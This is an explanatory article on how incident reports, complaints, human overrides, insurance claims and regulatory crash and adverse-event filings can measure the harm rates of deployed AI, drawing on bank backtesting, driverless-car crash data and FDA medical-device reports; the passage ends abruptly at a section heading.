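# Incidents, complaints and human overrides as outcome evidence for deployed AI

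## What defaults and losses give a bank's backtest

Outcome evidence for a deployed AI system is any record from after deployment that bears on whether the system's outputs were right or harmful. Banking has a well-developed form of it. A credit model predicts how likely a borrower is to default (fail to repay as agreed). After the bank lends, its accounts show over the following months who defaulted and how much money it lost. The bank can then run a backtest, which compares the model's past predictions with what happened.

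Many AI systems now in use leave no such record of whether their outputs were right, for example when a chatbot answers a question about medication or a program flags a benefit claim as fraudulent. The available evidence is instead a mixture of incident reports, complaints, appeals and corrections by staff. How much an analyst can conclude from this evidence depends on which properties of a default record it shares, and on whether the analyst can make up for the ones it lacks.

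### A backtest in numbers

Bank supervisors use the broader term outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), for fifteen years the main US text on the subject, defines it as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding actual outcomes. Backtesting is a form of outcomes analysis that must meet two conditions. The outcomes must come from a period that the developers did not use in building the model, since almost any model looks good on the data used to build it. The comparison must also run at a frequency that matches the forecast horizon, so a model of default within twelve months is tested on twelve-month results.

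Suppose such a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should then expect about 200 defaults. If defaults are independent of each other, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14, so chance could easily produce any count from about 172 to 228, which is two standard deviations either way. If 240 borrowers default, the count is about 2.9 standard deviations above the expected number. A count that high would occur only about three times in a thousand if the model were correct, so the bank has good reason to think the model underestimates the risk of default.

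That verdict depends heavily on the assumption that borrowers default independently. Borrowers share employers, regional housing markets and interest rates, so they tend to default together. If the true default rate is 1.5% in good years and 2.5% in bad ones, and half of all years are bad, the long-run average is still 2%, and a model that forecasts that average is exactly right. But the bank will see about 150 defaults in a good year and 250 in a bad one, so 240 is normal for a bad year. The standard deviation of the yearly count rises to about 52, which makes the gap of 40 less than 0.8 standard deviations.

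A very small correlation is enough to do this. For n loans with default probability p and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of defaults is np(1−p) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]. In the example, ρ is only about 0.0013, too small to notice in any pair of loans, but the formula multiplies it by 9,999. More years of data help, but more loans from the same year add little because they all go through the same economy. If the count averaged 240 over ten years, the gap would be back to about 2.4 standard deviations, and even that is too high because bad years tend to come in runs.

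A good year can also hide an error, since a model that predicted 1.5% would then look perfect. In 2011 the Federal Reserve called validation an important check in benign times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It also said that outcomes falling *consistently* outside a bank's preset thresholds should trigger adjusting or rebuilding a model. One year at 240 is a reason to examine the model more closely, but probably not to adjust or rebuild it.

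### What the test needs

Even with correlated defaults, the bank knows what it is arguing about. Four properties of the record make that possible:

- The event has a definition that the bank fixed beforehand, for instance ninety days behind on payments. Two clerks with the same account in front of them would classify it the same way.
- The number of cases is known. Without the 10,000, the 240 is not a rate of anything.
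- The horizon is fixed. Every loan gets the same twelve months in which to go wrong, and after that the count is closed.
- The record does not depend on anyone choosing to report. A missed payment shows up in the bank's ledger whether the borrower complains, apologises or disappears.

A default is a realised outcome, the event the model was meant to predict. The bank records whether each borrower defaulted, even if nobody complains.

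A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose 15,000 people applied and the bank refused the 5,000 with the worst scores. The model may have been badly wrong about many of them, but the bank has no defaults or repayments to check those scores against. The backtest therefore covers only one kind of mistake, lending to people who do not repay. It misses the mistake that hurts applicants, which is refusing people who would have repaid.

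Backtesting also takes time. A bank can't check a twelve-month default forecast for a loan made in January until the next January. The loss takes longer to measure, because it is whatever remains unpaid after the bank has tried to collect the debt and sold the collateral, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. A bank can also delay a default by rescheduling the loan.

The test also needs fairly common events. If the model predicted one default among 10,000 loans, three defaults would be triple the forecast, yet a correct model would produce three or more about 8% of the time. Many of the harms people fear from AI systems are similarly rare, so an analyst would need a very large number of cases even if every harm were recorded.

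### The US guidance, before and after April 2026

Three agencies share most federal bank supervision in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On April 17, 2026, they jointly replaced the 2011 guidance (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

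The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes outcomes analysis as a comparison of model outputs with real-world outcomes, but its instructions are looser. It mentions backtesting only as an example, alongside outlier analysis, without defining it or tying its frequency to the forecast horizon. In 2011 the supervisors wanted every model reviewed at least once a year. The new text sets no timetable for validation, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies added that where a model's design rests largely on expert judgment, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgment.

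The change is larger for overrides. An override occurs when staff depart from the system's output or correct it, as when a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model would have refused. The 2011 covering letter does not mention overrides, but in the full guidance attached to it, supervisors treated them as a sign that a model had limitations or was not working as intended. They wanted banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed revision.

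Overrides, complaints and incidents do not appear in the 2026 text. The closest passages are a remark that user feedback provides useful business insight and a reference to "overlays", which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output, usually for a whole portfolio. An overlay doesn't record disagreements with the model on individual cases. Banks can still track their overrides, but the interagency guidance no longer includes a recommendation to do so.

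The agencies wrote that the guidance contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and promised that banks will face no supervisory criticism for non-compliance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words the promise more narrowly, saying that non-compliance *alone* will not bring criticism. The qualification matters because, according to a footnote in the guidance, the agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The 2011 text was also formally non-binding, as Sullivan & Cromwell note, but its repeated references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how optional it was.

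The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers machine-learning credit scores. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank must rely on its general risk management for those systems.

The OCC announced all this in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Such a request lets agencies gather views before they decide whether to act, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) explained, and would impose no rules itself.

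The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, is a framework for the agency's own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, and it says the framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic kinds. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. Under the framework, a bank's monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Its internal reports may include incidents and customer remediation, meaning what the bank did to put things right for customers.

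So the supervisors still describe a comparison with outcomes for a credit score, but point towards incidents and remediation for a customer-service agent. The Federal Reserve foresaw the underlying problem in 2011, when it advised banks that lack the data for proper validation to pay more attention to the model's limitations, keep senior management informed and perhaps restrict the model's use. That advice is sensible, but it does not supply the missing measurement.

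### The records that remain

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer about an overdraft fee. If the customer never notices the charge, nothing enters any record. A customer who does notice may make a complaint, which is an expression of dissatisfaction to the bank or a regulator. If the bank refuses a refund, the customer can lodge an appeal, which is a request by the affected person, or someone acting for them, to reconsider a decision. The chatbot may already have handed the conversation to a clerk, which is an escalation. Escalation means passing a case from the AI system to a person, or from junior to senior staff. If the clerk corrected the chatbot's answer, the correction is an override. If anyone inside or outside the bank writes up the episode as a harmful event connected with the system, that account is an incident report.

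Incidents, complaints, escalations and overrides are all outcome evidence, and each depends on a person (or, for some escalations, software) noticing something and acting on it. They are also evidence of different things. A complaint may be about the fee rather than the answer. An escalation may mean that the chatbot failed, or that it worked as designed and passed on a question it could not handle. An override shows that one person disagreed with an output, but outcomes are needed to settle whether the person or the output was right.

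In random review, experts check cases drawn by chance, including cases nobody complained about. This costs money and the experts can be wrong, but it restores something close to the fourth property of the default record, because a case can be checked without anyone choosing to report it.

### From a count of reports to a rate of harm

One piece of arithmetic connects a pile of reports with the harm behind it:

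**expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability × share of reports that have arrived by now + false reports**

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, measured in miles, decisions or conversations, and it is the denominator of the harm rate. The reporting probability is the average chance that a harmful event is noticed and reported, though a death is usually far more likely to be reported than a wrong fee. Underreporting is the gap between the harmful events that occurred and those reported. Reporting delay is the time from a harmful output to its appearance in the record, and it affects what share of reports has arrived by now. A false report is a report of harm where the system did no harm or was not the cause.

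Default rates are easy to calculate from a bank's records. Once the twelve months are over, the reporting probability and the share of reports that has arrived are both close to one, and few reports are false, so the rate is the count divided by the exposure. None of this holds for voluntary reports. The invented systems below each have 50 reports on file.

| System | Exposure (decisions) | Harm rate | Harmful events | Reporting probability | Share arrived | False reports | Expected reports |
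|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 80% | 10 | 50 |
| B | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 10 | 50 |
| C | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50% | 80% | 10 | 50 |
| D | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0 | – | – | 50 | 50 |

Two systems can easily have files of the same length even though one, system B, harms people a hundred times as often as the other, system A. A might harm businesses that check every invoice, while most of the people B harms never learn that a machine was involved. System C is as dangerous as B per decision but has been used little, so anyone who doesn't know how many decisions each system has made will confuse it with A. System D has harmed nobody but may have been in the news.

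Collecting more reports would not remove the uncertainty in the harm rate. The random scatter in a count of 50 reports is about 7, or 14%, and that percentage would shrink as more reports arrived. But to get the harm rate, an analyst subtracts the false reports and divides by exposure, the reporting probability and the share of reports that have arrived so far, and more reports would not reduce the uncertainty in those terms. If the reporting probability could be anything from 1% to 50%, the harm rate is uncertain by a factor of 50 however many reports there are.

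Reports can still show how much the harm rate has changed, even if the probability that a harm gets reported is unknown. Suppose a company releases a new version of a system, and over equal exposure the reports rise from 50 to 90, including 10 false ones each time. If people notice and report harm as readily as before, and the same share of reports has arrived, the harm rate has doubled. But these conditions are easily broken. A newspaper story can suddenly raise the reporting probability. The new version has also usually had less time to collect reports. If 40% of its true reports had arrived, against 80% for the old version, an unchanged harm rate would produce 30 reports against 50, including the 10 false ones in each count, and look like an improvement. Statisticians can correct for the delay if they know how long earlier reports took to arrive.

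Reports also set a lower limit on harm. If investigators confirm that 40 of the 50 reports describe separate events in which the system caused harm, then it caused at least 40 harmful events in a million decisions. The true number is 100 for system A and 10,000 for system B. A lower limit can be enough to justify a recall or a lawsuit. Calling a system safe requires an upper limit, which can't be calculated without knowing the exposure and the chance that a harm gets reported.

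## Driverless-car crash reports, where the miles are known

The records for driverless taxis are unusually similar to a bank's. US regulators require the companies that run them to report crashes, and one company, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with no human at the wheel, so analysts can calculate its crash rate. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

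Driverless-car crash data still lack one part of a backtest, the forecast, because a driverless car, unlike a credit model, doesn't predict its own crashes. Researchers instead compare it with human drivers in the same cities, so the result also depends on the human record, and human drivers leave many of their crashes unreported.

### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle defects, first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names, and there were 106 of them in May 2026. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the thirty seconds before impact, even if the system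 handed control back to a person just before the crash.

Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car is hit. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day rule also covers any crash after which a vehicle needs towing. Reports of less serious self-driving crashes are due by the middle of the following month. Both deadlines run from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if nobody has verified the claim. Companies that report late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

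Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report every crash of a self-driving vehicle, however slight. They can now leave out a crash in which another vehicle hit theirs, if they expect the damage to be $1,000 or less and none of the five-day criteria apply. NHTSA also dropped a one-day deadline for the worst crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). A fall in raw counts after June 2025 may therefore result from these rule changes rather than from safer driving.

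The reporting probability for driverless fleets is probably close to one, at least for crashes that injure people. The operator owns the cars, which carry cameras and other sensors, and NHTSA checks the filings against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. The same order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. The reporting probability for their crashes is unknown, because private owners drive most of those cars and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash. NHTSA warns on the data's web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

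The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In an April comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a nonprofit research group that car insurers fund, asked for standardized monthly mileage by location from every fleet. NHTSA refused a month later. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and wrote that the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Reporting mileage would add to the companies' burden, and the agency can demand the figures during an investigation.

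That reasoning is sound for defects. One crash can expose a fault in how a car responds to a pedestrian, and a recall doesn't require knowing how many miles the cars drove. But the public gets a count of crashes without the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A similar lack of exposure data limits reports about AI medical devices. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give IIHS another chance to ask for the mileage.

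Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Other companies publish no figures or very limited ones, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The Institute studied the one company it could measure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal records of self-driving crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had often filed updates, and sometimes two companies had reported the same crash. Merging these records left 977 incidents. The researchers then removed 239 that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also removed two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

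Most of those 736 were still not comparable with human crashes. The human data came from police records, and around half of human crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). So the three researchers read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. An airbag deployment counted as reportable. A person who complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

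They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted all 159, which were 22% of the total. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, including 64 in which the Waymo car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

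The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes, so the true rate could be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The researchers also found 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023. We can't tell from this count and Waymo's 64 which company's cars crashed more often, because Cruise may have driven far fewer miles and the federal data don't include mileage.

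### How much the judgement matters

The 736 crashes include 372 involving driverless Waymo cars, so the researchers removed more than four-fifths of them after reading the reports. The table shows how the comparison changes with the rule for which crashes count. The last row uses a second study's figure for the share of crashes that are reportable.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
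|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as published | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", if the share were a quarter higher | 79 | 1.6 | 61% lower |

Without separating reportable crashes from the rest, Waymo's cars would appear to crash almost twice as often as people do. The published conclusion would survive many errors in that sorting. The researchers found that 17% of the 372 crashes were reportable, and about 203, or 55%, would have to be for Waymo to match the human rate. Errors of judgement on that scale seem very unlikely, given how minor most of the contacts are. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

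The Institute's count may still be somewhat low. Teoh and colleagues checked their method by looking at whether the federal record mentioned any police involvement. It did for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest, and they took this to mean that their method was conservative. But the rest numbered 577, so 16% is about 92 crashes. Across all 736 crashes, the percentages give about 180 with some police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. However, police may attend a robotaxi crash when they would ignore a similar one involving a private car, and they may attend without filing a report.

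The last row of the table comes from a rerun of the analysis by a different method. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to the same kind of federal reports. Among crashes selected the same way as the Institute's, the model classified 27% as at least possibly reportable, compared with the Institute's 22%. The paper lists no funder.

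Both readings depend on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang tested how much the wording matters by prompting the model to identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only 7 of them. Human readers may resist a company's framing better, but they can't recover a fact that the company left out, and companies redacted some descriptions entirely.

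The method is also slow. Companies file reports within days or weeks, but the Institute's results appeared about nineteen months after the last crash they cover. The researchers say that reading the descriptions is unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Correcting the human side instead

Waymo's own comparison is more current and much larger. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo funds and conducts this research, but it publishes the underlying mileage and crash lists, and journals have reviewed the method. Waymo also displays a quotation from the Institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", so the two groups have some connection.

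Waymo reports nearly all of its crashes and human drivers don't, so both Waymo and the Institute adjusted the data before comparing them. The Institute discarded minor crashes from the driverless data and left the human figures unchanged. Waymo kept every driverless crash in which anyone alleged an injury, and raised the human figures to account for an NHTSA estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes.

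Without the underreporting correction, the benchmark falls to 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.6, and the reduction becomes 1 − 0.67/2.6, or about 74%. The 32% underreporting estimate is a national figure with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. But underreporting can't be negative, so an error in the correction can't lower the reduction below 74%.

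The choice of roads turns out to matter more than the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. The Institute used whole urban areas. Both published human injury-crash rates, so they can be set side by side:

| Area | Waymo cars, by Waymo's count | Waymo's human benchmark | The same without the 32% correction | Human rate in the Institute's study |
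|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 2.56 | 1.49 |

All figures are injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's total includes Atlanta. The two human rates are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles once the correction is removed, but they differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. This difference probably also explains why San Francisco is Waymo's best large city in its own figures, at 90% below the benchmark, but one of its weaker cities in the Institute's figures.

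Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, since a taxi in the middle of San Francisco should not be compared with a commuter in a quiet suburb, but it is also a modelling choice by the company under evaluation. A test deliberately harsh on Waymo is to compare its broad count of its own injury crashes, 0.67, with the Institute's human rate, 1.49, which leaves out unreported crashes and gives no extra weight to dense districts. Waymo's rate is then about 55% lower. This figure is rough because the periods and mix of cities differ, but the result still favours Waymo.

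About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the Institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries even if the cars drive no better. Jang found injuries in 28% of the driverless crashes he compared and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% among driverless crashes with passengers aboard, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags fire whether or not a seat is occupied. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less frequent than the benchmark, with no correction for underreporting.

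The most severe harms are harder to measure. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash this way and lists a case as unknown until it gets one, so the latest count could rise. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. The Institute's study included no fatal crashes of self-driving cars, but at the average human driver's rate, only 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. Even if self-driving cars had fatal crashes at that same rate, there would have been a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

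The average driver is also a lenient standard in one respect, because the figures for human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company's cars could beat that average and still have a defect that a recall should fix.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are the closest equivalent in driving to a bank's realised losses. In a third-party liability claim, someone other than the policyholder demands payment for damage or injury that they attribute to the policyholder's vehicle. Insurers handle these claims and record what they pay for both driverless cars and human drivers.

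Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, led two studies of such claims with Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's own crash-rate papers. According to Waymo, that study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports these as reductions of 88% and 92% compared with all human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent models only, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

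Those percentages imply that human drivers would have generated about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo's two injury claims are a small number, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Even if Waymo's true expected count were seven, it would still be 72% below the human figure.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of sorting crashes from scratches, because the injured party has already decided whether the damage was worth pursuing. Underreporting also doesn't bias the comparison if people claim against Waymo as readily as against a private driver. They may well claim more readily, since Waymo has money and its cars record video, and in that case the true reduction is larger than the studies found. But a company could pay small claims directly and keep them out of the insurer's files, which would make its record look better than it is.

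A claim is also better evidence of who caused the harm. When another driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car, the crash is added to Waymo's count, but the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer. In 13 of the Institute's 64 crashes, another vehicle had run into the back of the Waymo car.

A claims record still falls short of a default record because it depends on somebody filing a claim and because the count isn't final after twelve months. Injured people may take a long time to claim, and insurers longer to settle, so the most recent miles always look a little too safe. There are also few claims to count. Jang estimates that Waymo had 5.6 reported crashes per million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, using mileage interpolated from the company's announcements. The second Swiss Re study found 0.43 claims per million miles, or roughly one for every thirteen reported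 crashes.

### Crash types without mileage

When companies publish no mileage, researchers can still study the kinds of crashes their cars have. Jang assembled 2,450 reported incidents from all the companies that file under the federal order. He compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers, focusing on cars with no driver aboard.

Two differences held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between a fifth and just over half of the human share. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because Jang could check the language model's sorting of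 those crashes against other fields in the reports, which he could not do directly for turns.

Each crash type's share of the total doesn't measure how often a car crashes. If left-turn collisions are 5% of a company's crashes and 10% of human drivers' crashes, the company's cars may be good at left turns, or they may crash so often in other situations that left-turn collisions make up a small share.

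Rear-end crashes offer a partial way around the missing miles. If other drivers hit a car from behind roughly in proportion to how much it drives, the number of those crashes can stand in for its mileage. Dividing the number of times the car rear-ends someone else by that number gives a crude crash rate. Among human drivers the ratio is one, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role. For self-driving cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, or about 12 crashes into the car ahead for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

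Waymo's mileage makes it possible to test this shortcut. In the Institute's data, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind thirteen times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front at 0.09 times the human rate. The shortcut makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is, because other drivers also ran into its cars about 40% less often per mile than into human-driven ones. A car that braked abruptly would be hit from behind more often, so the shortcut would make it look safer than it is.

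Without Waymo's crashes, Jang's ratio is 0.14, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.45. The other companies' cars also seem to hit the vehicle in front less often than human drivers do. The ratio covers only this kind of crash, so it doesn't give any company's overall crash rate.

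## Adverse-event reports on AI medical devices

US law also requires medical device makers to report certain harms, but nobody publishes how often doctors and patients use each device. An AI medical device applies machine learning to a medical task, such as marking possible tumours on a scan. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital (Lunde 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). For the rest, much of the public evidence on safety consists of reports that something went wrong.

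### Who must report, and what

The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and in 2026 it is moving the data to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA receives over two million reports a year on devices of all kinds, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must submit reports, and doctors and patients can do so voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

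Manufacturers submit more than 95% of reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* gives shares of about 0.5% for health facilities and 0.7% for voluntary reporters. So for a wrong AI result to enter the database, a doctor must usually notice the error, connect it with the device and tell the manufacturer, which must then judge it reportable. If the chances of those four steps were 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, about 5% of wrong results would be reported.

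The rules cover three kinds of event, which rapath's *What Must Be Reported* summarises:

- A death that the device may have caused or contributed to.
- A serious injury, meaning one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.
- A malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Nobody needs to have come to harm.

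Manufacturers have 30 days to report after they learn of an event, or five working days if it calls for urgent action to protect the public. The threshold for reporting is low, so a report records a suspicion that often nobody has verified. For example, eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires importers to report once information from any source "reasonably suggests" that a device may have played a part in a death or serious injury. The legal definition of "caused or contributed", which Chanrobles' *21 C.F.R. § 803.3* reproduces, also includes user error.

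### What 943 reports contain

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers had classed 857 of these (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. For devices without AI, 77% of reports were classed as malfunctions.

The paper describes "823 unique 510(k)-cleared devices that could be linked to" the 943 reports, but most of these devices can't have had a report. (The 510(k) route lets a device onto the market because it is substantially equivalent to one already there, usually without a new trial in patients.) Two products account for 594 of the reports, which leaves only 349 for the other 821 devices. The 823 must be the AI devices that the researchers searched for. A separate count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared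 Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading, as it found reports on only 36 of 691 AI devices.

Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but their own table doesn't support that figure. It groups the reports by type of device, and the four largest types, with 319, 275, 101 and 81 reports, make up 82% of the total. Four devices can't have more reports than the four largest types, so their share is at most 82%.

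The reports are still extremely concentrated in a few products, and not the ones you might expect. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes by comparing them with known profiles has 319 reports. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app, has 275. Neither product reads medical images, although Lin and colleagues found that 77% of AI devices belonged to radiology.

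These figures don't show that the two products are unusually dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers may be diligent about reporting, which would raise the count even if the products caused no more harm than others. Many of the glucose monitor's reported "malfunctions" were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

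Both reports of deaths concern the glucose monitor, and neither is evidence that AI caused a death. In November 2018 a woman told DarioHealth that her husband, a user, had died, but the device turned out to have had nothing to do with his death. In February 2019 the husband of another user reported her death, but she had many health problems and no evidence linked the monitor to her death.

An injury report about HeartFlow's heart-scan analysis is harder to classify. A patient received a negative result in January 2019, but later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst rather than the software, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label. But the regulation counts user error, so the company was arguably right to file the report. It would be wrong to count the case as a failure of the algorithm, though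 it may be a failure of the product as people used it.

The reports also lack basic facts. All 943 omit the location of the event, although this is mostly a fault of the database, since the same field is empty in 90% of reports on all devices. The event date is missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% for all devices. Without a date, an analyst can't calculate the reporting delay or tell which version of the software was running.

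The number of reports may understate the number of events, because one report can cover several. In August 2018 the FDA began letting makers of many devices combine malfunctions in quarterly summaries, according to Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries*. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible for summary reporting. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of summary reports on all kinds of devices. In 11% of those reports, the maker wrongly stated that there was only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 others.

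Reporting delays are easier to measure for medical devices in general than for AI devices alone. An analysis of 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022, which MedTech Dive covered, found that manufacturers filed 71% on time and 9% more than 180 days after learning of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports. The 30-day deadline runs only from when the manufacturer learns of the event, so a tumour that software missed in January and a doctor found in October can still be reported on time.

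### Errors that are not malfunctions

The reporting categories suit a device that breaks, but a diagnostic program can be faulty without any single result showing it. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that this isn't a malfunction, because one in five patients who get that result from a correct program should be healthy. If the program gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. To find the fault, someone must compare the predictions with the outcomes for all 100, as a bank does in a backtest.

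For the same reason, report counts can't show that a device performs worse for one group of patients. Software might miss ten of 200 tumours (5%) in one group and ten of 67 (15%) in another. Even if doctors reported every miss, the FDA would receive ten reports about each group and could not tell from them that the software was three times as likely to miss a tumour in the second.

Accuracy can also decline without any event that a person could report. A hospital may start using a program on sicker patients than those its developers tested it on, or the mix of patients may change gradually. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may just ignore it, and neither they nor the maker would consider that reportable. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of reports in three countries, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) expected particularly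 low reporting of such indirect harms.

### Recalls as a second signal

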